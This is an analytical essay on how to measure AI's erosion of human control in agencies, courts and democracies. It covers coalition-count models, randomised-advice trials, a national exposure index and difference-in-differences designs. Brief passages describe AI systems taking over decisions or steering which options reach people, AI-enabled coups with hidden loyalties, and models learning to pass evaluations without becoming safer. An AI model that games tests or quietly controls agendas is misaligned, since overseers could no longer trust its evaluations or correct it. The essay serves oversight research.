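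When choosing methods, the analysts took the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation if the agent favoured it, a difference that could still be chance in such a small trial. However, the agent's leanings on method alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated.

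More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. If an agency asked its policy staff whether AI had influenced them, their answers would probably understate its influence.

Measures for the other items on the list are less developed. Software could count the words, cross-references and exceptions in a statute long before chatbots existed, but the counts have become harder to interpret because AI helps officials write longer laws and also helps citizens find out what a law means. It would be more useful to test every year whether ordinary people can work out what a new law requires of them, with and without AI, but no such yearly test appears to exist.

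Researchers still lack an agreed definition of what to measure in the security services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even if it covers only military AI. It suggests that once the concept is clearer, studies that follow the same systems over time might detect a loss of control before the worst effects occur.

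The most important proposed measure, whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, remains mostly undeveloped. The *DOCKET* figures on how often agencies adopt commenters' wording cover one such mechanism. Little and Meng's count of elections lost by incumbents shows that voters can still change who governs, but not that a new government can change what its agencies do. Researchers could measure that by the delay between a change in the law and a change in agencies' decisions. Such a delay contributed to the unlawful welfare penalties that Australia's ombudsman found in 2025. An auditor could calculate the delay for every new rule that an automated system has to apply, and check whether it was getting longer.

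### Measures of users, models and companies

Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 list, have since helped produce data on a related question. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude on whether they could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not the user's own, or with actions that conflicted with the user's values. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates their position. If this happened to many people, an agency could receive thousands of comments from real citizens and still be misinformed about what they wanted.

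Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, mostly about personal matters such as relationships and health. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what users did next. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction scores would be a poor substitute for this kind of measure.

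Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want. This rule is sensible for individuals but would be too lenient for an oversight body, whose staff need some of the skills a system has replaced to check that system's work.

Other proposals score AI models or the companies that make them. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) scores AI producers on whether the people affected by their systems can shape the systems' goals, data and safeguards. Mushkani calls this pluralism, but it is different from having many independent voices in public life. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a measure of how much power different groups have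 to shape the AI industry. None of these proposals measures whether judges read AI drafts before signing them.

### Who can settle a decision?

The most general proposal comes from RAND, a US policy research organisation. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and it is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking which coalitions are decisive, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

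For example, suppose a licensing board has five members and decides by majority vote. (This example is not RAND's.) Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions. Suppose AI systems then replace the members one at a time.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | With only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
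| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With one AI member, four groups of people can still settle a case without it. With two, the three remaining people can do so only if they all agree. With three, only the AI members can decide alone.

Moon and Boudreaux hope that such metrics will show when a loss of control is speeding up. In the board example, the answer depends on which metric the analyst picks. As AI replaces members one by one, the number of all-human coalitions falls by six, then three, then one, so the loss seems to slow down. The number of all-AI coalitions stays the same for the first two replacements and then rises by one, three and six, so the loss seems to speed up. The average number of people in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 each time, so the loss seems steady. An analyst should therefore choose the metric before looking at the data.

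The counts also ignore how members vote. If the two AI members run on the same model, they may always agree. If they do, and each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way, the AI members get their way in seven cases out of eight, losing only when all three people vote against them. If all five members voted independently, each would get their way in about 69 percent of cases. Counting the two AI systems as one member with two votes would be more realistic.

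### Three pathways and an end state

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human control. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in the decision. If two of the five board members retire and nobody replaces them, the majority needed for a decision falls from three people to two. All three minimal coalitions are still entirely human, so checking only their composition would miss the change.

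The second pathway is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. For example, the board could keep all five people and add two AI members. A majority would then be four votes, and only 5 of the 35 minimal coalitions would consist entirely of people, even though no person has lost a seat. Replacing members, as in the table, combines both pathways.

The third is AI agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach human decision-makers. It needs separate treatment because the counts can miss it completely.

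The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nothing can then happen without that group, and nobody else is needed. A jury that must be unanimous meets this condition, with the whole jury as the coalition, and so does a dictatorship, with a coalition of one member. To tell whether people have lost control to AI, an analyst therefore also has to check who is in the coalition.

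In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to reverse such a loss. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions at once would be expensive and complicated. These are plausible assumptions about the world, but they don't follow from counting coalitions.

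*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes effective human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, intended only as shorthand. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Three AI members on the licensing board would therefore not have permanent control, and would be much less worrying, if a parliament with no AI members could dismiss them next week. An analyst could apply this test to the board by counting coalitions in the body that appoints its members.

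### When does an adviser become a member?

Very few AI systems have a formal vote, so an analyst who used only the written rules would find that humans still make all the decisions in nearly every court and audit office, as they did before AI. Boudreaux's description is broader because it includes AI systems that "effectively become members" of the deciding group, but it is hard to decide when that has happened.

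The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues suggests a test, which is to vary the AI's advice at random and see how often the decision follows it. Suppose all five people on the board use the same assistant, and each independently follows the assistant's leaning 86 percent of the time, as the analysts did on choices about method. The majority would then side with the assistant about 98 percent of the time. Under the written rules, all ten minimal coalitions would still consist entirely of people, so the rules would not show the assistant's influence. The analysts were working alone on problems with two defensible answers, so the figure for a real board could be much lower, especially if its members discussed each case before voting.

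### When AI chooses the options

Suppose a town committee of five people has to award a bus contract. It receives 20 bids, an AI system shortlists two, and the committee votes between them. Any three members can decide the result, so human control is complete by the counts. But if the system dropped a bid that all five members would have preferred, no coalition can choose it. The committee has compared only one of the 190 possible pairs of bids. Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the pathways, because people don't know about the options they never see.

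The counts change if the model also records who selects the options. For a bid to win, the AI system has to shortlist it and three people have to vote for it. Each of the ten minimal coalitions has four members, the AI system and three people, so none consists only of people. The system can block any bid by itself, though it can't force one on the committee if members are free to reject the whole shortlist. Because the minimal coalitions have grown from three members to four, someone who looked only at their size might think control had become more widely shared.

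Letting any three members put a dropped bid back on the list could formally restore human control. Three people would again be enough to choose any bid, and all ten coalitions would be human. But members would use this power only if they knew what the system had dropped, which is another reason to keep the kind of log of omitted material that Niu proposes.

The order of votes can matter as much as the shortlist. Suppose two members of a five-person committee rank three bids in the order A, B, C, another two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the committee first votes between two bids and then puts the winner against the third, the bid that enters last always wins. An AI system that only prepared the agenda could therefore pick the winner, even though people cast every vote. This requires an unusual split of opinions,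 and it works only if members vote for the bid they prefer at each step.

Moon and Boudreaux recognize this problem and want researchers to design benchmarks that show when AI determines which alternatives reach people. One possible benchmark for shortlists is an experiment in which staff add one randomly chosen discarded bid to each shortlist of two, without telling the committee which bid they added. If committees chose the restored bid about a third of the time, the system would be discarding bids as good as those it kept. If they almost never chose it, the system would probably be discarding weaker bids.

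### The planned agency audits

RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux notes that developers currently assess new models for other dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks. He would track changes in how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He described the audits as work in progress in June 2026, and nobody appears to have published a trial since.

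Auditing a new model would reveal only some of its effects, because the same model can support a judge's reasoning in one court and replace it in another. RAND would therefore also have to audit the setting where the model is used. Boudreaux seems to intend this, since he speaks of different decision-making contexts.

RAND could run a first trial of the audit without waiting for an institution to fail, using offices whose situation is already known, such as one where reviewers catch most planted errors and one where they catch almost none. If the audit gave similar results for both, there would be little reason to trust it elsewhere.

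Moon and Boudreaux also want minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, which would need careful wording. One rule might require that people can always decide without AI, and another might require that AI can never decide without people. On a five-member board with majority voting, both rules allow up to two AI members. If the board needs four votes out of five, the first rule allows only one AI member, while the second allows three. With two or three AI members, neither the people nor the AI members could decide alone, so the board might often fail to reach a decision.

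The researchers also say that organisations should check whether they could return decisions to people if they had to. An office that regularly sent some cases to officials without the AI's recommendation would already be collecting part of the evidence needed for this check.

### An index of national exposure

The CORDA index is a 2026 pilot attempt to score countries on their vulnerability to democratic backsliding that AI could worsen. CORDA is a small organisation that describes itself as a group of students in its call for applicants, *CORDA Democracy Preservation Fellowship open until Monday, 30.03*. *CORDA Democracy Fellowship* describes the fellowship as part-time, unpaid and eight weeks long.

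The index covers 27 countries, which its makers chose for their geographical and political variety. It groups indicators under five "drivers" of political change:

- **Economic inequality:** automation displaces workers, and the state depends less on taxing them.
- **Information environment:** synthetic content and targeted propaganda spread.
- **Elite defection:** AI concentrates wealth and upsets the balance among powerful groups.
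- **State capacity:** AI develops faster than governments can regulate it.
- **Polarisation:** social media algorithms amplify outrage.

Higher scores mean less exposure. Denmark has the highest, 86.2, and China the lowest, 28.6. All of the top ten are liberal democracies.

This ranking is plausible, but much of it comes from how the makers built the index. Only 29 of the 117 indicators concern AI, and the other 88 measure the general health of a democracy. The makers included these 88 so that authoritarian states would lose more points than democracies with the same level of AI, because a small amount of AI may be more dangerous where power is already concentrated. That may well be true, but the high scores of democracies then partly reflect this assumption. A useful check would be to rank the countries on the 29 AI indicators alone and compare the result with V-Dem's ranking. The full index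 adds little if it mostly reproduces V-Dem's order.

To put different indicators on one scale, the makers used min-max normalisation:

Score = (country's value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

The scores are relative if the best and worst values come from the 27 countries themselves, as is usual. If every country's courts got worse by the same amount, no score would change. The World Bank's indicators had the same weakness for most of their history.

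Missing data can also raise a country's score. The index averages only the indicators available for each country, although its makers limited how much data could be missing. A country with scores of 80, 80, 80, 80 and 30 would average 70. If its government stopped publishing the figures behind the 30, the average would rise to 80.

### Why New Zealand drops nine places

New Zealand ranks 10th of the 27 countries when the makers take the ordinary average of the five driver scores, but 19th when they use the geometric average, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. It drops because its polarisation score is relatively weak, and a single weak score lowers the geometric average more than the ordinary one.

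Two invented countries show the effect:

| | Five driver scores | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 85, 85, 85, 85, 40 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
| Country B | 75, 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Country A is ahead by the first method and behind by the second. The ordinary average is appropriate if good regulators and a strong economy can make up for bitter political divisions, while the geometric average is better if one serious weakness can undermine everything else. CORDA's makers chose the ordinary average mainly because it is simpler, and they are still debating the choice. They report that the ranking hardly changed when they varied other decisions, such as how to weight the indicators or fill gaps in the data.

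A bigger problem is that polarisation caused New Zealand's fall. In the makers' own tests, the polarisation indicators fit together much less well than those in the other groups, so they may not measure a single thing. Polarisation is also the lowest of the five scores for every country in the top two-thirds of the ranking. The order of the democracies therefore depends a good deal on the part of the index that its makers trust least. New Zealand's government would learn more from the five separate scores than from whether the country ranks 10th or 19th.

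### What the index leaves out

The index's makers call it an early pilot and list several gaps. The most serious is that, under state capacity, they considered only whether regulators can keep up with AI companies, not what happens when ministries and security services use AI themselves. An AI system that answered to a head of state could replace officials who might have refused an order, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this kind of restraint.

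This gap could matter most for countries at the top of the ranking. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy, and lists heads of state and military officials among those most likely to try. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that AI developers check systems for hidden loyalties. An index could track both measures by counting the suppliers of a government's critical systems and recording whether anyone independent has inspected those systems. Suppliers would be hard to count for military systems, but most countries publish at least some of their civilian contracts.

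The index also treats AI as a tool, not as an agent that acts with some independence, and it does not count benefits such as better public services or fact-checking. Its drivers mostly concern political actors who exploit AI, though its makers accept that AI could also damage democracy without anyone intending it, for example by weakening people's critical thinking. The index therefore leaves out most of the erosion that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe.

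Still, the makers have a good reason to measure exposure. They argue that existing indices record threats only after they have done damage, which may be too late if the damage is hard to undo. Fire inspectors can judge a building's risk before a fire because past fires have shown which features are dangerous. Nobody has comparable evidence yet about AI and democracies.

To get such evidence, researchers could publish the scores now and check in five or ten years whether the more exposed countries had declined more. They would have to allow for each country's starting point, because a country like China has little democracy left to lose. With only 27 countries, the correlation between exposure and later decline would also have to be at least 0.38 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a real but weaker link. Researchers could test the 88 general indicators sooner by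 calculating them for 2010 and checking whether they would have singled out Hungary and Poland. They could not do this for the 29 AI indicators, which have no comparable history.

### Exposure, adoption and actual loss

The proposals differ in what they measure, so a government couldn't simply choose the cheapest.

| Proposal | What it measures | Data needed | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
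| Published lists of AI tools | Adoption | Disclosure by the agency | Depends on how complete the list is |
| CORDA index | Exposure | Public data on each country | Ranking mostly survives changes in method; no test against later events |
| Coalition counts | Formal control | Rules and membership, plus who selects the options | The mathematics; no published use on a real institution |
| Agency audits | Likely effect of a new model on human decisions | Not yet settled | No published trial |
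| Randomised advice | Influence on decisions | Control over what the AI recommends | One trial with 50 analysts |
| Ratings of conversations | Risk to individual users | The AI company's private records | Some users later regretted acting on AI advice |

Estimates of the money and time these measures would take are mostly guesswork. Country indices are relatively cheap because they reuse data that others have collected. Future of Life Institute's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $157,565 for a similar index, which covers how AI enables the concentration of power under all kinds of government. An analyst could count coalitions from a committee's written rules in an afternoon, but finding out whether its members decide for themselves would take months and require their cooperation. The ratings by Sharma and colleagues depended on access to Claude's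 conversations, so outsiders could not repeat them without Anthropic's help.

None of these measures directly shows that an institution has become less able to do its job. Randomised advice comes closest, because it reveals who is really making a choice, and a public agency could adapt it. The agency would give officials old cases in which either of two decisions would have been lawful and reasonable, attach an AI recommendation picked by a coin flip, and count how often officials follow it. Because the cases are old, the coin flip would not affect anyone's benefit or licence. About 200 cases would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that officials followed the recommendation 60 percent of the time instead of 50.

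A high result wouldn't by itself show harm, because an official who lets the AI choose between two equally good decisions does no harm in that case. Without AI, though, some officials lean towards leniency and others towards strictness, so claimants don't all face the same bias. If every official follows one system, its leaning affects every claimant, and 10,000 individually defensible decisions can add up to a policy that no minister or parliament chose. The agency could check for this by repeating the test without the coin flip, letting the system recommend what it normally would, and comparing the overall pattern with decisions that officials made alone.

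## How could AI's effect be told apart from other causes and from harmless change?

A measure can show that an office is getting worse without showing why. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), cut staff and deployed AI agents in the same year, and either could make an office worse. Its workforce fell from about 102,000 to about 74,000 during 2025, according to AP's *IRS did better than expected after slashing staff, except on the phone* (2026). The cuts reached offices that protect taxpayers from the agency's mistakes. Fox Rothschild's *Taxpayer Advocate Offers Candid Assessment of State of IRS Workforce* (2025) reports that the Independent Office of Appeals lost over 28 percent of its staff and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an internal watchdog, lost nearly a quarter. In November 2025, Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that both offices were getting AI agents.

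This was partly planned. FedScoop reports that the Treasury secretary had told lawmakers an "AI boom" would make up for some of the lost staff. If taxpayers' appeals now get less careful attention, the cause could be the missing staff, the AI agents or pressure from the administration that made the cuts. The cuts may also have made the AI worse, because some IRS units cut the people who supported their AI projects.

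The agency handled refunds better than expected in 2026, but people who needed its help often struggled to get it. Either a staff shortage or a practice of automating easy cases and neglecting hard ones could explain this.

Overloaded institutions also have the most reason to adopt AI, as the Brazilian control office did. A researcher who simply compared adopters with non-adopters might therefore find longer backlogs and more mistakes among the adopters, even if AI had helped every one of them.

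### Why comparing countries doesn't settle it

One tempting approach is to collect many countries' governance scores over several years and check whether they fall where AI spreads. The usual model is:

Score = β × AI + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect absorbs whatever stays constant about a country, such as its constitution, and the year effect absorbs whatever affects every country at once, such as a pandemic. β then describes how a country's score moves when its AI measure rises more than other countries' measures do.

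Zakharkina (2025), in *Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?*, used this model for 97 countries from 2021 to 2024. In a version that also drew on differences between countries, a government that scored 10 points higher on an AI readiness index scored about 0.04 higher on a governance index that runs from 0 to 1. With country and year effects included, it scored about 0.01 lower, a difference that could be chance. The strong positive link probably arose because rich, well-run countries do well on both indices. The study also measured governments' readiness for AI rather than their use of it.

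Chehoudi, in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, applied the same kind of model to 72 countries and found that more AI development was associated with less democracy. But the data run from 2010 to 2023, so most of them predate ChatGPT.

Neither study can separate the effect of AI from the effect of a budget cut. Suppose a government cuts its audit office's budget and buys AI to fill the gap in the same year. The country effect doesn't absorb the cut, because the cut is new, and the year effect doesn't either, because other countries made no such cut. Without separate data on the cut, a researcher using the model would attribute the whole decline to AI. The same error would occur with the fall in the US democracy score in 2025 if AI use also grew unusually fast there that year. And if AI weakened courts everywhere at the same rate, the year effect would absorb the damage and β would be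 zero.

The influence may also run from institutions to AI. Using surveys from 47 countries, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found in *Democracy and AI Acceptance* that people in less democratic countries are more accepting of AI. The pattern was about the same when they used democracy scores from 2017, which the recent AI boom can't have affected. A government will probably find AI easier to introduce if its citizens accept it, though acceptance is not the same as adoption. National adoption also depends heavily on income and on how many people do white-collar work, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026).

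*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests that "more controlled" systems, such as a court or a hospital, will be easier to measure. These systems have fewer influences to account for than a whole democracy, and they keep records.

### One hundred courts and a drafting tool

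Suppose a country's judiciary introduces an AI drafting tool in 50 courts in January 2027 and in another 50 in January 2030. Reviewers sample each court's rulings every year and record how many answer the losing side's main argument.

| | 2026 | 2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| Late adopters | 88% | 82% | −6 points |

Most observational studies of judges and AI compare outcomes before and after adoption, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026). Here, that comparison would attribute the full 12-point loss to the tool. But the late adopters lost 6 points without the tool, perhaps because of a national budget cut, so the tool's estimated effect is the remaining 6 points. Subtracting the late adopters' loss in this way, a method called difference-in-differences, rules out causes that hit both groups equally and any permanent difference between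 the groups. With 40 rulings per court in each of the two years, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about three points either way.

The late adopters can serve as a comparison group only until they adopt the tool themselves. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI drafting tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared the two groups during that gap and found that the tool changed the petitions but not their outcomes. Eleven weeks is long enough to see petitions change, but any loss of skill among judges would probably take years, so the judiciary would have to keep AI out of some courts for that long.

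Researchers also need to know when each court began using the tool, because measuring from a justice ministry's launch date could make a sudden change look gradual. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers whose employer told them to use AI, demonstrates this problem with a simulation. Each simulated programmer's output jumped when they started using AI, but the jump looked like a gradual rise when the researchers aligned everyone by the date of the employer's order.

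**Trends before adoption.** Early adopters may have been getting worse before they adopted the tool. Suppose their share of rulings that answered the main argument fell from 94 to 90 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the late adopters' share held steady at 88. If the early adopters had kept losing an extra 4 points every three years, the tool could explain only 2 of the 6 points. This check can rule out a decline that was already under way, but not a shock that arrives together with the tool, such as a ministry dismissing a court's clerks on the day it installs the software.

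If an AI drafting tool is making rulings worse, the decline should be mainly among judges who use it for most of their drafts, with hardly any among those who tried it twice. Finding this pattern would rule out causes unrelated to how much judges use the tool, such as a disruptive move to a new building. But the judges with the most cases may both use the tool most and write the hastiest rulings, so caseload could produce the same pattern.

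**Outcomes the tool should not affect.** Los Angeles County courts are testing an AI drafting tool called Learned Hand, which judges will use mainly for civil motions, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). If the tool in the example were also limited to civil cases, criminal rulings from the same courts would provide a check. A loss of clerks should harm both kinds of ruling, so if only the civil ones got worse, a court-wide staffing problem would be an unlikely cause. The check is weaker if the same judges handle both, because the tool might give them more time for criminal cases, or they might carry careless habits over from civil ones.

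The judiciary could avoid many of these problems by drawing lots to decide which courts go first. Overloaded courts would then be about equally common in both groups. If the judiciary can't train all 100 courts at once anyway, a lottery adds almost no burden.

### What studies of real courts have found

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) applied several of these checks to the rise in self-represented litigants in US federal courts. Shah and Levy had found no group unaffected by chatbots. Zhang and colleagues treated prisoners as approximately unaffected and compared their petitions with other civil cases in the same 89 districts.

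Relative to prisoners' petitions, the share of other cases with a self-represented party was 0.3 percentage points above its fiscal 2022 level in 2023, 1.5 points above it in 2024 and 6.6 points above it in 2025. This relative share had already been rising slightly before ChatGPT, and allowing for that trend reduced the 2025 figure to 5.7 points. The effect grew as ChatGPT's weekly users increased from about 40 million to 150 million and then 490 million. There was no rise in California's small-claims courts, where people fill in a one-page form and lawyers may not appear.

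This is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, don't establish that AI was the cause. Their timing evidence can't distinguish AI from other gradual changes. Prisoners are also an awkward comparison group, because about 90 percent of their petitions already involved a self-represented party, so the share had little room to rise. More self-represented cases may mean better access to the courts, overloaded courts or both, so the study provides little evidence about the courts' health.

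The best evidence on judges comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani rulings and statutes, and training on how to use it. A second group of 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 got only the course.

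Training on the tool greatly increased its use. Judges trained on it logged in about 56 more times each than the control group, which had no access to it. Judges who got the tool with the general course logged in only about 10 more times each than the control group. As a check, the researchers also asked about familiarity with Microsoft Office and search engines, which the tool should not affect, and found that it hardly differed between the groups.

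Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where more judges were trained in March 2024 with districts where fewer were. A district where about a fifth of judges had been trained resolved 6.3 percent more cases than it otherwise would have. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1 percent, which could be chance. The researchers also used GPT to compare earlier and later rulings by the same judge, drawn from about 4,000 that judges had submitted during the course. GPT picked the later ruling as the better one in about 59 percent of pairs from judges trained on JudgeGPT and 42 percent of pairs from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample agreed with GPT almost as often as with each other.

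These results are evidence against the claim that AI inevitably makes courts worse, at least in the first year and in a court system with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. They are weaker evidence about slow erosion. Higher courts take years to hear appeals, so nobody knows yet whether they will reverse more of these rulings. About a fifth of the judges' prompts asked JudgeGPT to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge. And 55 percent of the judges in the control group said they often used generative AI, so the trial partly compared heavier AI use with lighter use.

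The researchers could test for lost skill by asking judges from all three groups to decide the same past case without AI. Because a lottery created the groups, a clear difference between them would be hard to explain by anything except the tool and the training. *AI and Judicial Productivity*, by Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, describes a smaller trial in Brazil with a similar gap. Court clerks whose software grouped similar documents produced 37 percent more case files a day, but that figure measures only output, not skill.

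### Most alarms may be false

Studies like these take years, so a government that wants early warning will also need simpler signs, such as a sharp fall in the time officials spend on each review. Many of these warnings will come from harmless changes.

Suppose a country has 1,000 agencies and 20 of them are eroding. A warning sign catches 80 percent of the eroding agencies, which is 16. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 980 sound ones, which is 98. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, are right. The sign is fairly accurate, but false alarms outnumber real ones by about six to one because sound agencies are so much more common.

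Requiring a second sign changes the result, as long as the two signs' errors are independent. The table is based on the assumption that the second sign is as accurate as the first.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Eroding agencies flagged | Sound agencies flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Both signs, with independent mistakes | 13 | 10 | 57% |
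| Both signs, when half the false alarms coincide | 13 | 49 | 21% |
| Either sign | 19 | 186 | 9% |

Requiring both signs means the government misses about seven eroding agencies instead of four. The third row is the most worrying, because a single harmless change can trigger two signs. If a vendor improves its system, officials have fewer errors to correct, so review times and override rates both fall. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be a better second sign, because a more accurate system doesn't by itself stop reviewers from catching them. It might make reviewers less alert, but that would be a real loss. The government would need to run this more expensive test only in the 114 agencies that the first sign had flagged.

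Repeating the check every year raises the chance of a false alarm. If each year's mistakes are independent, a sound agency has a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look rather than a penalty.

The figure of 20 eroding agencies is an assumption. If there were 200, two out of three agencies flagged by the first sign alone would actually be eroding. A government could estimate the true number by thoroughly auditing a random sample of agencies, including ones that no sign had flagged.

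### What happens once a measure has consequences

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people know they are being judged by it. Suppose a ministry tries to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring officials to override 5 percent of an AI system's recommendations. An office with 10,000 recommendations could meet the target by rejecting 500 at random. If the system errs in 2 percent of cases, those 500 would include about 10 of its 200 errors and 490 correct recommendations, so the overrides would make the office's decisions worse overall.

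*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that this problem is built into AI oversight. The people who design tests of AI models and the companies whose models are tested belong to the same system and face the same pressures. Developers learn what evaluators look for, and models can learn to do well on a test without becoming safer, so a better test helps only until they adapt to it. Although the article is about model tests, its argument also applies to institutions that use AI.

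They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Their other example, the Hubble Space Telescope, didn't involve cheating. It went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instruments used to check the mirror were faulty and nobody had made an effective independent check.

Outsiders can limit gaming if they have access to the real work. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing cars on ordinary roads, where the software didn't recognise a test. An auditor can similarly choose cases at random after officials have decided them. Because the office doesn't know which cases the auditor will pick, it has to handle all of them well. If it mishandles 5 percent, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one mishandled case.

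Random audits work well against offices that prepare only for inspections, but the office still keeps the records, and an auditor can learn little from an agency that saved only its final letter. Offices can also tailor their work to the audit standard. If auditors check whether a ruling answers the losing side's main argument, a court can tell its drafting tool to add a paragraph that appears to do so. Asking the judge to explain the ruling without notes is harder to game.

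Gasser and colleagues recommend regular independent reviews of the measures themselves, several evaluators with different incentives, and expiry dates after which a measure lapses unless someone shows it still works. Auditors could do a simple version of this by keeping one measure that has no consequences for anyone, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the official override rate improved for three years while that share stayed flat, the official rate would have stopped being useful.

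### Have baselines and access to data improved?

In January 2025, Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off surveys or experiments. A workshop with 16 investigators and researchers then produced four questions for anyone trying to measure impact better: how to detect AI use, what baseline to compare with, whether the system is controlled or sprawling, and what else influences it.

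Good baselines exist for some problems, such as online fraud, where records of losses predate generative AI. But for disinformation campaigns, Lai and colleagues found mostly scattered case studies that nobody had combined into a consistent series. Some questions need two baselines. To find out whether fake research papers were eroding trust in science, for example, researchers would need earlier figures for both unreliable papers and trust.

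Baselines for courts have improved somewhat, mainly because researchers have used old records. Zhang and colleagues built a series on self-representation that starts in 2005, and anyone can still analyse rulings from before 2022. But nobody can go back and test how skilled officials were before AI. In Pakistan, only about a quarter of judges were familiar with tools such as ChatGPT when the trial began, but by the follow-up survey more than half of the control group used generative AI often. If courts wait a few more years to measure skill, there may be few judges left who work without AI.

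The other obstacle was access to data. Lai and colleagues expected some studies to need AI companies' help to link people's AI use to what happened to them, which raises privacy problems. They also suggested that courts ask everyone involved in a case whether and how they used AI.

Companies have since released much more about who uses their products. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares use of Claude across countries, and *The Jagged Global Economy* draws on country figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's records of when individual companies first adopted its business product. Comparing early and late adopters requires dates like these, but the study uses them to examine companies, not courts.

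Public bodies have disclosed less about their use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI in the IRS's inventory in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research projects. GAO also found that the inventory left out some of the ways the agency was using AI. Under state rules, judges in Los Angeles should consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but no rule requires them to do so. A researcher who wanted to compare rulings written with and without the AI tool Learned Hand would need the court to identify which were which.
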